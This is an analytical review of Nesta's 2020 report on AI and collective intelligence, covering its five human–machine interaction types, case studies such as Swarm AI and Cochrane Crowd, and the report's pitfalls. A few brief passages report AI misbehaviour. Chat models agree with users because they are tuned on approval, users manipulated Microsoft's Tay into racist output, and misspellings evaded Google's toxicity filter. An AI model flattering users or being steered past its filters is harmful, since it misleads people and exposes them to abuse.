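# The Future of Minds and Machines: Nesta's 2020 report on AI and collective intelligence

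## How Nesta came to write the report, 2018 to March 2020

Nesta's *The Future of Minds and Machines* is a March 2020 report on how groups of people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can work together. Aleks Berditchevskaia and Peter Baeck wrote it mainly for people in public bodies and charities who had some experience of involving the public and wanted to know what AI could add. It is about collective intelligence, the greater capacity a group gains when people combine information, ideas and skills, often with the help of technology. Examples include volunteers sorting photographs of galaxies for astronomers and residents ranking proposals for a city's budget. Berditchevskaia and Baeck group the ways AI is used in such efforts into five patterns, illustrate them with real projects, warn how combining AI with collective intelligence can go wrong, and end with recommendations to governments,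 funders and researchers.

### Nesta and its Centre

According to Nesta, it began in 1998 as a British public body, the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts, with £250 million from the National Lottery. In April 2012 ministers abolished the public body and moved its endowment, worth £321 million, into a trust under a new charity, according to the government notice *Nesta becomes an independent charity* (2012). Income from the endowment let Nesta work on subjects that had little funding, which in 2018 included collective intelligence.

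Geoff Mulgan, then Nesta's chief executive, and Baeck gave their reasons in *Developing a new Centre For Collective Intelligence Design*, written in the first half of that year. They expected many of the biggest gains from AI to come from combining it with the intelligence of groups, and thought hardly any institution was working out how to do this. There was far less research on collective intelligence than on AI. They also wanted to start from problems and choose the technology afterwards. Their examples were how a city might manage its air quality and how cancer care could use patients' experience as well as medical knowledge.

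The Centre for Collective Intelligence Design opened on 17 September 2018 with an event that Nesta ran jointly with the publisher SAGE. A designer who attended wrote about it in Bromford Lab's *Nesta launch The Centre for Collective Intelligence Design*, and passed on a warning from citizen science, research in which volunteers from the public collect, sort or interpret data. The warning was that people are happy to count penguins or look for new galaxies, but become uncomfortable and take part less when the stakes are higher, as in spotting cancer cells.

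The Centre also made 12 grants in April 2019, worth £250,000 in all, and that September it opened a second round of £500,000 with the Wellcome Trust, the Cloudera Foundation and Omidyar Network (Nesta, 2019). Two of the first recipients, the San Francisco company Unanimous AI and the Belgian participation platform CitizenLab, appear in the report as examples. Unanimous AI's product has its own case study, which does not mention the grant. The grants were small, roughly £20,000 each, and probably did not change what Berditchevskaia and Baeck wrote. Still, Nesta was funding the field while describing it and, in the last chapter, urging others to fund it, so the more glowing case studies are worth reading with that in mind.

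### The date

Work on the report started around May 2019. In September Nesta put a preview online as background to a panel at its 2019 Collective Intelligence Conference. In it, Berditchevskaia and Baeck wrote that they had been mapping the field for four months. The preview already has the five patterns, though in a different order, and many of the design problems that the final version discusses. It also has the premise that there are very few fields where AI on its own is likely to solve complex problems.

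Some people date the report to 2019, probably because of the preview, but the final text gives user figures as of January 2020 and cites web pages consulted on 13 February 2020. Nesta's *Smarter data for better AI* (2020) advertised a launch event for the report on the morning of 17 February, and the report's imprint gives March 2020. Most likely Nesta presented the findings in February and published the finished report a few weeks later, so March 2020 is the date to cite. By then Mulgan had left, and a new chief executive, Ravi Gurumurthy, had been in post since December.

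### How they gathered the evidence

An outside agency, the LAMA Development and Cooperation Agency, did the background research and a horizon scan, a broad search for early signs of new practice. Berditchevskaia and Baeck added a literature review and interviews. Some of their information about the projects came from the people who ran them. They thank about thirty people by name for interviews or comments, including Colin Megill of Polis, a platform that maps where a crowd's opinions agree, and Louis Rosenberg of Unanimous AI.

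The search produced a longlist of over 150 collective intelligence projects that used AI, and the final analysis drew on about 50 of them. (One of Nesta's endnotes refers to an analysis of 150 projects. A later endnote, which is more specific and probably right, refers to 150 projects found and about 50 analysed.) Nesta published twenty case studies on a companion web page, and seven of them are in the printed report.

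According to the endnote, the 50 projects covered a range of methods and sectors. That variety is useful for a typology, but the sample is a poor basis for saying how often AI helps, because a project that failed quietly in 2017 had little chance of reaching the longlist. Berditchevskaia and Baeck acknowledge that they cannot claim to be exhaustive, that most projects do not document their methods in detail or explain what else they considered, and that very few publish their costs or the trade-offs they faced. The missing costs are a serious gap for the intended readers, such as a council officer deciding whether AI is worth paying for.

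### What they mean by AI and by collective intelligence

The Future of Minds and Machines borrows its definition of AI from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which describes agents that receive percepts from their environment and take actions that affect it. This definition covers search engines, film recommenders and robots. Usually, though, the report uses "AI" more narrowly to mean machine learning, where a program improves at a task by extracting patterns from many examples. In supervised learning, people label the examples first. For instance, volunteers mark thousands of photographs with the name of the animal in each, and the program learns to name the animals in new photographs. Unsupervised learning works without labels, and a government can use it to group thousands of suggestions from citizens into themes.

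In 2020, developers mostly trained and used each AI model for a single task. In Nesta's *How human and machine intelligence are different*, the web version of one chapter of the report, Berditchevskaia and Baeck say that these methods show little ability to transfer a skill from one problem to another, though a footnote excepts techniques designed for transfer. They say almost nothing about large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write, summarise and converse. Their entry on language technology describes systems that understand and translate text and might "potentially simulate language".

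The Future of Minds and Machines describes three forms of collective intelligence. The oldest connects people with people. On CitizenLab, for example, residents submit ideas and set spending priorities, and the results go to their local government. The second connects people with data, as when volunteers for the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team trace roads and buildings from satellite images to make maps for aid agencies. The third connects data with data. Dataminr, a commercial warning service, combines social media posts with other sources and alerts its clients when a crisis seems to be unfolding.

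This last form fits the definition badly. Someone who posts a photograph of a flood is not working with anybody, and may never learn that Dataminr has used it. By counting such passive contributors as members of a collective, Berditchevskaia and Baeck make their field much larger and include projects that are hard to tell apart from ordinary data mining.

### Why varied errors help a crowd

The report's main argument for large and mixed groups is statistical. Suppose the true value of something is 100, and four people guess 80, 95, 110 and 125. They are wrong by 20, 5, 10 and 25, so the average error is 15. But the mean of the four guesses is off by only 2.5, at 102.5, because the errors of the low guesses cancel most of the errors of the high ones.

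If the same four people make errors of the same size but all guess too high, at 105, 110, 120 and 125, their average error is still 15. The mean of their guesses is now 115, so the group is also off by 15 and gains nothing by pooling them.

A piece of algebra covers both cases. The squared error of the group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses, that is, the average squared distance of each guess from the group's mean:

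(group error)² = average of (individual error)² − variance of the guesses

In both groups the average squared individual error is 287.5. Subtracting the variance of the guesses gives the squared error of the group's average. The first group's variance is 281.25, which leaves 6.25, so its average is off by 2.5. The second group's is 62.5, which leaves 225, so its average is off by 15. For a given level of individual skill, disagreement reduces the group's error, and anything that makes people copy one another without making them more accurate increases it. This is why Nesta asks projects to let people contribute independently, and why Berditchevskaia and Baeck worry about low-status members keeping quiet. The algebra applies to estimates that can be averaged, and is much less useful for disputes about values, where there is no true figure from which to measure error.

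### The table of human and machine strengths

The case for adding AI to such a group rests on a similar idea, that machines and people are good at different things. Berditchevskaia and Baeck show this in a diagram, arranged below with corresponding entries side by side.

| Machine intelligence | Human intelligence |
|---|---|
| Consistent (inflexible) performance | Flexible (inconsistent) performance |
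| Can learn from (many) examples | Can learn from (few) examples |
| Can interpret high-dimensional data | Contextual awareness and reasoning |
| Scale and speed | Curiosity and intent |
| Not vulnerable to social bias | Moral and ethical judgement |
| | Emotional intelligence |

Berditchevskaia and Baeck take their example of a job that suits a machine from Epistemonikos, a medical search engine that uses machine learning to pick out systematic reviews, the studies that pool all the research on a clinical question. Doctors agreed long ago on what a systematic review is, and the reviews follow a few standard templates, so the papers the model sorts resemble those it was trained on. In epidemics and extreme weather, however, the situation moves away from the training data, a mismatch that Nesta calls dataset drift, and nobody can guarantee that the model's predictions still hold. Berditchevskaia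 and Baeck want people to compensate for this, because people can notice that something has changed and adjust.

The table described the systems of 2020 fairly, with one exception, but it has aged quickly. In May 2020, two months after the report came out, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a large language model that had been trained on an enormous amount of text but could then take up a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt. Learning from a few examples was no longer a human speciality, at least for tasks that can be put into words.

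Machines have also become more flexible. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can translate a letter, read a chart, write and test software, and reason through a problem that nobody trained it on. These models also have the inconsistency that the table attributes to people, and can answer the same question differently when it is slightly reworded. The table's description of people, "flexible (inconsistent)", now fits these models better than its description of machines, "consistent (inflexible)".

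Current models reason well about the context they are given, but they lack local, recent information, such as a bridge closure that morning, until someone reports it. Much of what a crowd supplies is this kind of knowledge. Models recognise and respond to feelings in text fluently, which is enough for many of the uses in the report, whether or not they feel anything. Moral judgement is harder to score. A model can argue a moral case competently, but accountability is another reason to leave such decisions to people, since citizens can vote an official out. There may be no way to measure curiosity and intent that would settle whether machines have them. Machines' advantages in scale, speed and handling complex data have grown.

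The argument for combining people and machines still stands, but it needs a different basis. The algebra of the four guesses requires the two sides' errors to differ, not that each side have talents the other lacks. Averaging a model's estimate with a group's can improve it even when the model beats every member, provided that the members make different errors from the model and are not too much less accurate. Togelius (2026) makes a related argument in *Complementary Intelligence* that asking whether humans or machines are "more intelligent" treats intelligence as a single quantity, when what matters is the difference in kind. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it is close to Berditchevskaia and Baeck's doubts about the value of reducing intelligence to one number, for machines or for people.

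The exception is the entry "not vulnerable to social bias", which was already doubtful in 2020. In a later chapter, Nesta cites studies of criminal justice and social welfare in which AI systems "reinforce historical biases". The two passages can be reconciled if "social bias" is read narrowly. When Berditchevskaia and Baeck discuss social bias in groups, they mean things like deferring to high-status members and dismissing ideas that don't match the group's assumptions. A program that sorts photographs doesn't defer to anybody, but it can still learn a prejudice from its training data. A reader who sees only the table would miss that distinction and could easily conclude that AI is neutral. Even the narrow reading has since failed for the most widely used systems, because chat models, which developers tune partly on what people approve of, tend to agree with the user.

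## The five ways people and machines work together, and the cases behind them

Before discussing AI, Berditchevskaia and Baeck describe three difficulties groups have without it. The first is making sense of data. A project may collect thousands of photographs or proposals of uneven quality that somebody must organise before anyone can use them. The second is setting rules for exchanging information and skills. They cite research in which well-timed breaks from group discussion helped people solve problems, and warn that communities without a shared record repeat old mistakes. The third is overcoming cognitive biases and limits, such as deference to high-status members and the inability to keep more than a few ideas in mind. These difficulties can make each other worse, as when a badly organised website gives volunteers more information than they can take in.

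The report then lists eight kinds of value that AI can add. AI can process more data faster, find new causal connections and sort knowledge into categories. It can streamline processes, model whole systems such as a city's traffic, and give more people access to rare expertise. It can also suggest solutions people would not normally consider, and improve how group members interact while they work. The list is optimistic in places. For instance, finding a cause takes much more than finding a pattern in a large dataset.

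The five interaction types describe who does what and in what order. Nesta's *A framework for understanding how AI and CI interact*, the web version of the chapter, covers four of them. The fifth has its own chapter because it involves people improving AI, rather than the reverse. Nesta's 2019 preview, which was partly inspired by a scheme for classifying digital labour platforms, grouped volunteers who label images for a machine with sensors, as suppliers of data. The final version places people who actively do microtasks (small pieces of work, such as labelling one image) in the turn-taking type and keeps only passive contributors with the sensors.

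### Machines working on data from people and sensors

In this type, people or sensors produce data independently, and a machine then analyses all of it together. The case study is OneSoil, an app for farmers. Its software takes free images from the European Union's Copernicus satellites, marks each field's boundaries, identifies the crop and calculates a vegetation index, a rough measure of plant health. It adds readings from ground sensors, such as soil moisture. Farmers and their staff see the result on a map that OneSoil refreshes every two to five days, and can correct a wrongly identified crop or attach notes and photographs.

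That last step makes OneSoil an awkward example, because a farmer who corrects the map is an active contributor, although Nesta allows a project to combine several types. As evidence of success, Nesta reports that OneSoil has mapped more than 35 million fields in Europe, but it cites no outside source for the figure. Software can outline a field from a satellite image without the farmer's knowledge, so the number is little guide to how many farmers use the app, and it doesn't measure their harvests. Nesta also calls OneSoil a "non-profit platform" in one chapter and a "precision agriculture company" in another, so it is unclear who gains from the farmers' corrections.

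### People and machines taking turns

Here people and machines work on different parts of a problem, and the project puts their results together. Nesta's main example is the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass killings so that governments and charities can act early. It worked like this:

1. In an annual survey, experts compared countries in pairs and chose the one more likely to have a new mass killing. Most people find that easier than putting a number on the risk, and enough comparisons produce a ranking.
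2. The project used the survey to help choose 17 higher-risk countries to follow closely.
3. For a year, a crowd of forecasters estimated the probability of events in those countries and could revise their estimates as circumstances changed. The project combined the estimates, a method called crowd forecasting.
4. Alongside this, statistical models calculated a risk score from more than 30 variables, including population size and measures of civil liberties. One model was a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the historical data.
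5. The project produced a ranked list of more than 160 countries.

The project included the crowd mainly because it updated its statistical models only once a year. A coup in March might not affect a country's score for months, whereas a forecaster could react the same day. This is a sensible answer to dataset drift, but Nesta does not explain how the project weighed the experts, the crowd and the models when they disagreed, and gives no accuracy figures for any of them.

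In support, Nesta cites earlier research suggesting that a crowd of non-specialists can predict geopolitical events better than individual intelligence analysts. Groups often do better than individuals because their members' errors partly cancel, but this doesn't show whether the crowd added anything to the statistical model. That is hard to test. If forecasters give a country a 5 per cent chance of a mass killing and none happens, they may have been right or wrong, and seventeen countries over one year provide very few events for scoring forecasts.

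### People and machines working at the same time

Nesta describes this type as AI joining a group and working with it on the same task in real time. Most of the examples came from laboratories and games. Nesta calls Swarm AI, made by Unanimous AI, a rare real-world example. It also has the most impressive figure, a 33 per cent cut in radiologists' errors.

The number comes from an experiment with eight radiologists and 50 chest X-rays, reported in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence employed to Amplify Diagnostic Accuracy in Radiology* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2018). Each radiologist first looked at an X-ray alone and estimated the probability of pneumonia. Then all eight saw a puck on their screens, surrounded by ranges of probability, and each used a mouse-controlled magnet to pull it towards an answer. They could change their minds as they watched the puck move. The software weighted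 each person's pull by their behaviour, such as whether they held firm or wavered. Once the puck settled on a range, the group repeated the exercise to choose an exact figure.

The radiologists were right 73 per cent of the time on average when working alone, and 82 per cent of the time as a swarm. Errors fell by a third, from 27 to 18 per cent, which means four to five fewer errors in a set of 50 X-rays.

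Nesta adds that the swarm made 22 per cent fewer errors than an AI system on its own, but this misreads the result and understates the swarm's advantage. The AI system, a Stanford model called CheXNet, was right 60 per cent of the time and the swarm 82 per cent, a difference of 22 percentage points. This means the swarm made 55 per cent fewer errors. Rosenberg and colleagues thought their X-rays might be harder than average, because CheXNet had done better in earlier tests.

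The bigger problem is the comparison with individuals. Eight doctors who vote will usually beat the average doctor among them, but the experiment did not compare the swarm with a vote. The radiologists also got a second look at each image before the swarm answered, which might have helped even without the swarm. When they answered alone, they could choose only one of five ranges, and the middle range, 40 to 60 per cent, straddled the 50 per cent cut-off for a diagnosis. The swarm went on to pick an exact number. Four of the six authors worked for Unanimous AI, and Rosenberg, who runs the company, told Radiology Today that he had offered radiologists a way to "take the crown back for the people".

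Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues had already published a fairer test before Nesta's report came out, in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2019). They divided 13 radiologists into two groups, had both assess the same 50 X-rays, and this time included a majority vote.

| Method | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone, on average | 76% |
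| Majority vote | 80% |
| Swarm | 84% |
| CheXMax, a retrained version of CheXNet | 82% |
| CheXMax, with the swarm deciding its uncertain cases | 91% |

The swarm's advantage over a vote is about half its advantage over individuals. It amounts to two or three X-rays per group and is statistically significant only when the two groups' results are pooled. Each session took two hours, so the group of seven spent roughly 17 minutes of specialist time on each X-ray, including their individual assessments. Patel and colleagues concede that a swarm may not be necessary for such a simple task. Four of Patel's co-authors worked for Unanimous AI, and the US National Science Foundation partly funded the work.

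CheXMax and the swarm were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. CheXMax caught 90 per cent of the pneumonia cases but wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in 23 per cent of the patients without it. The swarm caught only 70 per cent of the cases but wrongly diagnosed only 7 per cent of the patients without pneumonia. When they disagreed, each was right half the time. The researchers let CheXMax decide the cases where it was confident and gave the other 20 X-rays to the swarm, and this combination did better than either alone. They did not repeat the test on a fresh set of X-rays, and the models are now old, so the exact figure matters less than the reason for the gain.

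This combination belongs to the turn-taking type, since the machine goes first and people handle what it leaves. In the swarm itself, no software analyzes the X-ray, and the algorithms only weigh the radiologists' pulls. So in Nesta's leading example of people and AI solving a task together, the people do all the diagnosis, and the best result in this research came from a different interaction type. Autodesk's design software, another of Nesta's examples, fits the description better. When a designer changes the width of a room, for example, the program produces new layouts.

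### Machines connecting people, knowledge and tasks

In the matching type, people solve the problem, and AI decides which people, documents or tasks to connect them with. Nesta's example is Wefarm, a free service for small-scale farmers in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. Farmers can send a question by text message without internet access. Software identifies the language (English, Kiswahili, Luganda or Runyankore), works out what the farmer is asking, and sends the question to the members best placed to answer, who reply within minutes.

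Wefarm makes good use of a modest technology, because a farmer with a problem usually has no way of knowing who else has solved it. Nesta's usage figures are less convincing, and again have no outside source. It reports almost two million users in Kenya and Uganda and more than 40,000 questions and answers a day. Its preview, about six months earlier, gave more than one million users and the same number of daily messages. Either someone updated only the user count, or the network nearly doubled without any increase in messages, which would suggest that many members had stopped using it after signing up. Nesta also doesn't report how often the advice was correct, which matters a good deal when strangers are advising on pesticides. Wefarm raised about $11 million from investors in 2021.

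### People improving and checking AI

The fifth type covers what people can do for AI, from choosing research questions and collecting training data to testing models and auditing their results. Common Voice, run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is the example of data collection. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, other volunteers check the recordings against the text, and Mozilla releases the collection for anyone to use. The project aims to make speech recognition work for accents and languages that commercial products neglect.

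By January 2020 volunteers had recorded almost 2,500 hours of speech in 29 languages for Common Voice, according to Nesta, which appears to have taken the figure from the project. Nesta adds that the leading systems could need up to 10,000 hours of checked recordings. Common Voice had an average of about 86 hours per language, so it was a promising start but did not yet rival those systems. Nesta reports no test of whether models trained on the recordings understood neglected accents any better. By 2024 the collection had grown to more than 30,000 hours in over 120 languages, although Mozilla stopped developing Deep Speech, the recognition software that was meant to go with it.

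The case for auditing is CAT Lab, a research group at Cornell University that designs experiments with online communities. Nesta reports that reposting a community's rules on the discussion site Reddit raised compliance by 8 per cent. The group's founder, Matias (2016), gives the original account in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*. For 29 days, he and the moderators of Reddit's science forum displayed the rules at the top of some discussions and not others. The experiment covered 2,190 posts and 18,264 comments by newcomers. The moderators avoided learning which discussions displayed the rules and removed comments as usual.

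Posting the rules raised the chance that a newcomer's comment complied by 8 percentage points. Moderators had removed about 52 per cent of newcomers' comments in the month before, so compliance rose from roughly 48 to 56 per cent. Newcomers also posted 70 per cent more comments on average. At these rates, where there had been 100 newcomer comments, with 52 removed, there would now be 170, with about 75 removed. The forum would gain many more acceptable comments, but its volunteer moderators would have more to delete. Nesta leaves out this side effect, though Matias notes that removals may have increased.

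This is much better evidence than the other cases have. Matias had an interest in the outcome, since he had created the software that ran the trial and was inviting other communities to use it, but he published his analysis plan. He also acknowledges that the rules may have changed who chose to comment rather than how anyone behaved. The evidence is less relevant, though, because the trial tested a notice, not an AI system. Nesta presents the result as a counterweight to the bad behaviour that Reddit's ranking algorithm encourages, but nobody measured the algorithm's effect.

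Another of Matias's trials would have suited the chapter better. Nieman Lab's *Reddit's /r/worldnews community used a series of nudges to push users* (2017) describes how researchers encouraged readers of Reddit's world news forum to fact-check doubtful stories. Comments with links doubled, and the stories' scores halved, which pushed the stories further down the page. People had changed what an algorithm promoted without touching its code, which Matias called an "AI nudge".

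The same result may not hold everywhere. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven kinds of message on 4,081 people using a simulated newsfeed, and none significantly changed how much participants engaged with harmful content. The results may differ because these participants saw the message only once, on entering, and were not joining a real community with moderators.

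### Other ways to sort the same projects

Berditchevskaia and Baeck knew of no earlier framework for how crowds and machines interact. Researchers have since proposed other frameworks. In *AI for collective intelligence*, Riedl and De Cremer (2025) ask which of three group functions AI improves: memory, attention or reasoning. Collective memory is roughly knowing who knows what, attention is coordinating who works on what and when, and reasoning is agreeing on what to aim for. Gupta and Woolley had already used the same three functions in *Articulating the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Collective Intelligence*.

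On this view, Wefarm is an aid to memory. The Early Warning Project's expert survey directs attention, because it helps decide which 17 countries the crowd will watch. This way of sorting projects is closer to Nesta's three difficulties than to its five types, and it is probably a better starting point for someone who has a problem but no project yet. Nesta's types become useful later, when the organiser has to decide what to ask of people. *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence* (Riedl and De Cremer, 2025) also distinguishes AI that contributes to a solution directly from AI that coordinates the people who do. With that distinction, Nesta would have classified Swarm AI correctly.

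Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, model a group as a network of people and AI systems, whose roles range from assistant to manager. The links between them lie in three layers: physical contact, exchange of information, and thinking. This model can show differences that Nesta's types obscure. Radiologists are the same nodes whether they vote or work in a swarm, but only those in a swarm can see where the others are pulling. Such links can spread knowledge but also lead people to copy each other's mistakes. Cui and Yasseri cite research in which more connections improved a group's performance up to a point and then harmed it. They admit that the links in the thinking layer are hard to determine, so for most real projects the model can help describe a group but can't be used for calculations.

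Sorting the cases by how people and machines interact helps explain how far people's contributions stay independent of each other. Forecasters who answer separately make varied errors, while people who work together in real time may make more similar ones. A matching system can narrow the range of people who are asked to contribute. The types are harder to tell apart now than in 2020, because a single chat model can sort a group's messages, answer its questions and offer an opinion in the same conversation.

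The five types can't be used to predict when a combination will beat both the people and the AI working alone, which Cui and Yasseri call complementary team performance. As with the four guesses, it helps if the two sides make different mistakes and neither is much less accurate than the other. The X-ray research suggests that the model's own uncertainty also needs to be a usable guide to which cases to hand over. If any of these conditions is missing, the gain could shrink or vanish, even if the people and the machine take turns in the same order. An organiser can check for a gain by giving the same sample of cases to the people, the AI and the combination, with a simple vote or average of the people's answers as their baseline. None of the case studies in The Future of Minds and Machines reports such a test.

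## How the report said AI can weaken a group, and what later evidence shows

Berditchevskaia and Baeck devote two chapters to what can go wrong. One describes four pitfalls, and the other sets out six design trade-offs. Both chapters name many projects but contain hardly any measurements, so readers need other research to judge how serious the risks are.

### The four pitfalls

Nesta's *Common pitfalls of AI & CI integration*, the web version of the first of these chapters, starts with "big tech hubris", which means launching an AI tool without thinking enough about how people will behave around it. Google Flu Trends, for example, estimated the spread of flu from what people typed into Google. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google's engineers had searched 50 million terms for those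 that best fitted 1,152 data points, so some of the matches were coincidences. People's searches also changed, partly because Google kept altering its search engine. Nesta suggests that up-to-date public health data might have helped. Lazer and colleagues had already shown that adding official figures from a few weeks earlier made the estimates much better.

Unlike Flu Trends, Nesta's other two examples faced people trying to defeat them. Detox, a project of Wikipedia and Google's Jigsaw unit, used labels from a crowd to train software to spot toxic comments. Nesta warns that such a filter may work only until abusive users find a way round it. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) showed that misspelling an insult or putting a full stop in the middle of it could sharply lower the toxicity score given by a related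 Jigsaw filter. Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist comments in March 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Nesta recommends checking regularly for weaknesses that hostile users could exploit. That suits Detox and Tay, but Flu Trends needed regular comparison with the official figures.

The second pitfall is that platforms can reward attention at the expense of discussion. Nesta criticises ranking systems that favour whatever people click on, and names Reddit and the forums 4chan and 8chan. The last two are odd examples, because 4chan mostly puts the thread with the newest reply at the top, which requires no AI. The problems on both forums probably have more to do with anonymity and light moderation. Nesta also cites CAT Lab's rule-posting trial here, as evidence that communities can push back.

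Partnerships can also stall, because public services' data is often split between several organisations that have to agree on who shares what and who pays. Nesta's example is Firecast 3.0, an improved fire-risk model that the New York City Fire Department had long promised. Nesta blames organisational culture for the delay but cites no source, and the problem may have been within the department rather than between partners.

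The last pitfall is strain on the social contract, the unwritten understanding of what a government may do with what it knows about people. Nesta mentions facial recognition in China and bans on it in parts of the US and Europe. It also says that public bodies often lack the staff to examine a commercial system before buying it. Because the report counts passive contributors as members of a collective, a surveillance system can look like a collective intelligence project, and the only real differences are whether the people agreed and whether they benefit.

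### Accuracy, costs, openness and trust

Nesta's *Design choices at the heart of AI for CI* covers the six trade-offs. Five of them concern accuracy, running costs, costs to society, openness and trust.

Berditchevskaia and Baeck advise projects to settle for "good enough" accuracy. Nesta's 2019 preview explained that if experts and volunteers check the results anyway, another 1 or 2 per cent of accuracy may not be worth the money. Software that only sorts cases for people to examine can be allowed mistakes that would be unacceptable in a diagnosis. Berditchevskaia and Baeck also want projects to understand their tools, and cite NamSor, a gender-classification company that switched to simpler models so that it could work with a university. That advice is harder to follow in 2026, because the easiest option for a small charity is now to rent a general-purpose model from a large company. The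 rented model will usually be more accurate than anything the charity could train, but nobody at the charity can inspect it.

AI also adds the cost of specialists, computing and data storage. Nesta suggests that private partners could pay some of this, citing iCarbonX, a Chinese AI company that had partnered with the patient network PatientsLikeMe. That partnership ended before the report came out. In 2019 the US government made iCarbonX sell its stake because of national security concerns, and an American health insurer bought the network. The patients who had shared their medical histories had no say in either deal, which shows how relying on a sponsor to save money can leave a project with a problem of trust.

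Among the harms to society, Nesta lists poor working conditions for the people who label data, biased decisions and environmental damage. It quotes an estimate that training one of the latest models at the time could emit as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. That estimate was for an automated search for a model design, which used an unusual amount of computing compared with ordinary training. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, used Google's own data and put the true figure 88 times lower. However, developers now use far more computing than they did in 2019, so emissions are still a reasonable concern even though the estimate was too high.

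Openness helps others check and reuse a project's work. The participation project vTaiwan, for example, ran its whole process on open-source tools. But publishing data from a disaster zone or a health project can expose the people who supplied it. Nesta offers no rule for deciding what to publish, and there probably isn't a general one.

On trust, Nesta cites experiments by Cesar Hidalgo and colleagues in which people judged human decisions by the intention behind them and machine decisions by the harm they caused. Some social workers and judges ignore automated advice, while others show automation bias and trust it more than their own expertise. An organiser therefore has to guard against both too much and too little trust in the same team.

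### What is left for the volunteers

The remaining trade-off, between efficiency and volunteers' experience, has the most research behind it. Snapshot Wisconsin, which runs on the large citizen science platform Zooniverse, asks volunteers to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Cochrane Crowd belongs to Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, and its volunteers read short records of medical papers to find randomised controlled trials. Both projects used volunteers' answers to train a classifier, which then took over the easiest cases. Willi, Pitman and colleagues (2019) reported that software cut the human effort in a live Zooniverse test by 43 per cent without loss of accuracy. In a University of Minnesota news release about the research, a co-founder of Zooniverse welcomed the chance for volunteers to focus on "the harder, rarer classifications".

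Nesta thinks this may drive volunteers away. It says evaluations of both projects found a risk of making the tasks "too hard" and "too monotonous", but its sources don't quite support this. The endnote for "too hard" gives only a surname, an initial and a year, and matches no entry in the bibliography. It most likely refers to *Living systematic reviews* (Thomas, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2017), which reported on accuracy and workload and had no finding about motivation. For "too monotonous", Nesta cites *Citizen science frontiers* (Trouille, Lintott and Fortson, 2019). That article does warn that design choices can accidentally reduce volunteers' engagement, but it discusses several Zooniverse projects and is not an evaluation of Snapshot Wisconsin.

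Thomas and colleagues did report impressive results. Volunteers had classified more than 415,000 records, and several people had to check each one before the system accepted or rejected it. The crowd correctly recognised 99 per cent of trials and 99 per cent of the other records. The classifier trained on their answers could discard 60 to 80 per cent of the irrelevant records while losing fewer than 1 per cent of the trials. The researchers admit that even one missing study can change a review's conclusions, but argue that tired people miss studies too.

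Suppose a search finds 10,000 records, of which 500 are trials. The classifier removes between 5,700 and 7,600 of the others and loses at most about five trials. Volunteers then have roughly 2,400 to 4,300 records to read, and between one in nine and one in five is a trial, compared with one in 20 before. But the remaining records that are not trials mostly resemble trials. According to *Working with a new kind of team*, an account of the project, the classifier came to handle about 70 per cent of incoming records, "leaving the trickier records for the humans".

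Harder records seem to lower accuracy. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a systematic review, tried Cochrane Crowd on 10,198 records from a search in October 2024. The volunteers had to recognise trials that included people without a clinical diagnosis, and they found 109 of the 123 eligible studies, or 89 per cent. The reviewers attributed the missed studies to the complexity of the task and to training with only five practice records. Better training might recover much of the loss. The trial did not test whether volunteers enjoyed the work less.

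The best evidence on motivation predates Nesta's report and comes from a different wildlife project, Snapshot Serengeti. MICO's *Blank and non-blank images in Snapshot Serengeti* describes an experiment that a European research project ran with Zooniverse in July 2015. About 71 per cent of the project's photographs had no animal in them, so removing these could save volunteers time. The researchers randomly assigned 1,882 volunteers to see 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent blank images, or the usual mixture. Volunteers who saw fewer blanks stayed for less time on average. The group with no blanks stayed for a statistically significantly shorter time than both the 80 per cent group and the group that saw the usual mixture.

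So the blank images helped to keep people interested. One volunteer compared the work to "panning for gold", and the researchers suggest that an animal is more exciting when it comes as a surprise, much as an occasional win keeps gamblers playing. However, the researchers could use only 1,506 of the 4,204 sessions, because many had included images from outside the experiment. Longer sessions are also not necessarily more useful. Someone whose images are 80 per cent blank has to look at five times as many as someone with no blanks to see the same number of animals, so removing the blanks could still produce more identifications, even if volunteers leave earlier.

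Nesta was probably right to worry about motivation, but "too monotonous" misses part of the problem, because the volunteers in the Serengeti experiment had too few dull images. A project could keep some easy or empty images in the mix and measure whether people stay. *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science* (Segal, Gal and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same difficulty. Most volunteers make only a few contributions before they leave, so a system that speeds up the work must not also make them leave sooner.

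### Discussion without a reply button

Polis is Nesta's example of a platform designed to avoid the second pitfall. Someone opens a topic, such as how to regulate ride-hailing apps, and participants submit short statements. Everyone else can agree, disagree or pass. The software groups people who voted alike, shows a map of these groups, and searches for statements that every group supports.

Ranking statements by overall support would not find such statements. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. Statement A has the support of 95 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one, or 78 per cent overall. Statement B has the support of 70 per cent of each group, so A would win a simple vote. Polis instead multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, with a small adjustment for statements that few people have voted on. This gives about 0.10 for A and 0.49 for B, so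 B ranks well above A.

Polis's designers deliberately left out replies, so people who disagree with a statement have to write their own, which everyone can then vote on. This removes the easiest way to start a quarrel or gang up on somebody, but it also prevents participants from asking for a reason or answering an objection, which is a large part of what deliberation usually means. Polis is very good at finding where people already agree, but less suited to changing their minds.

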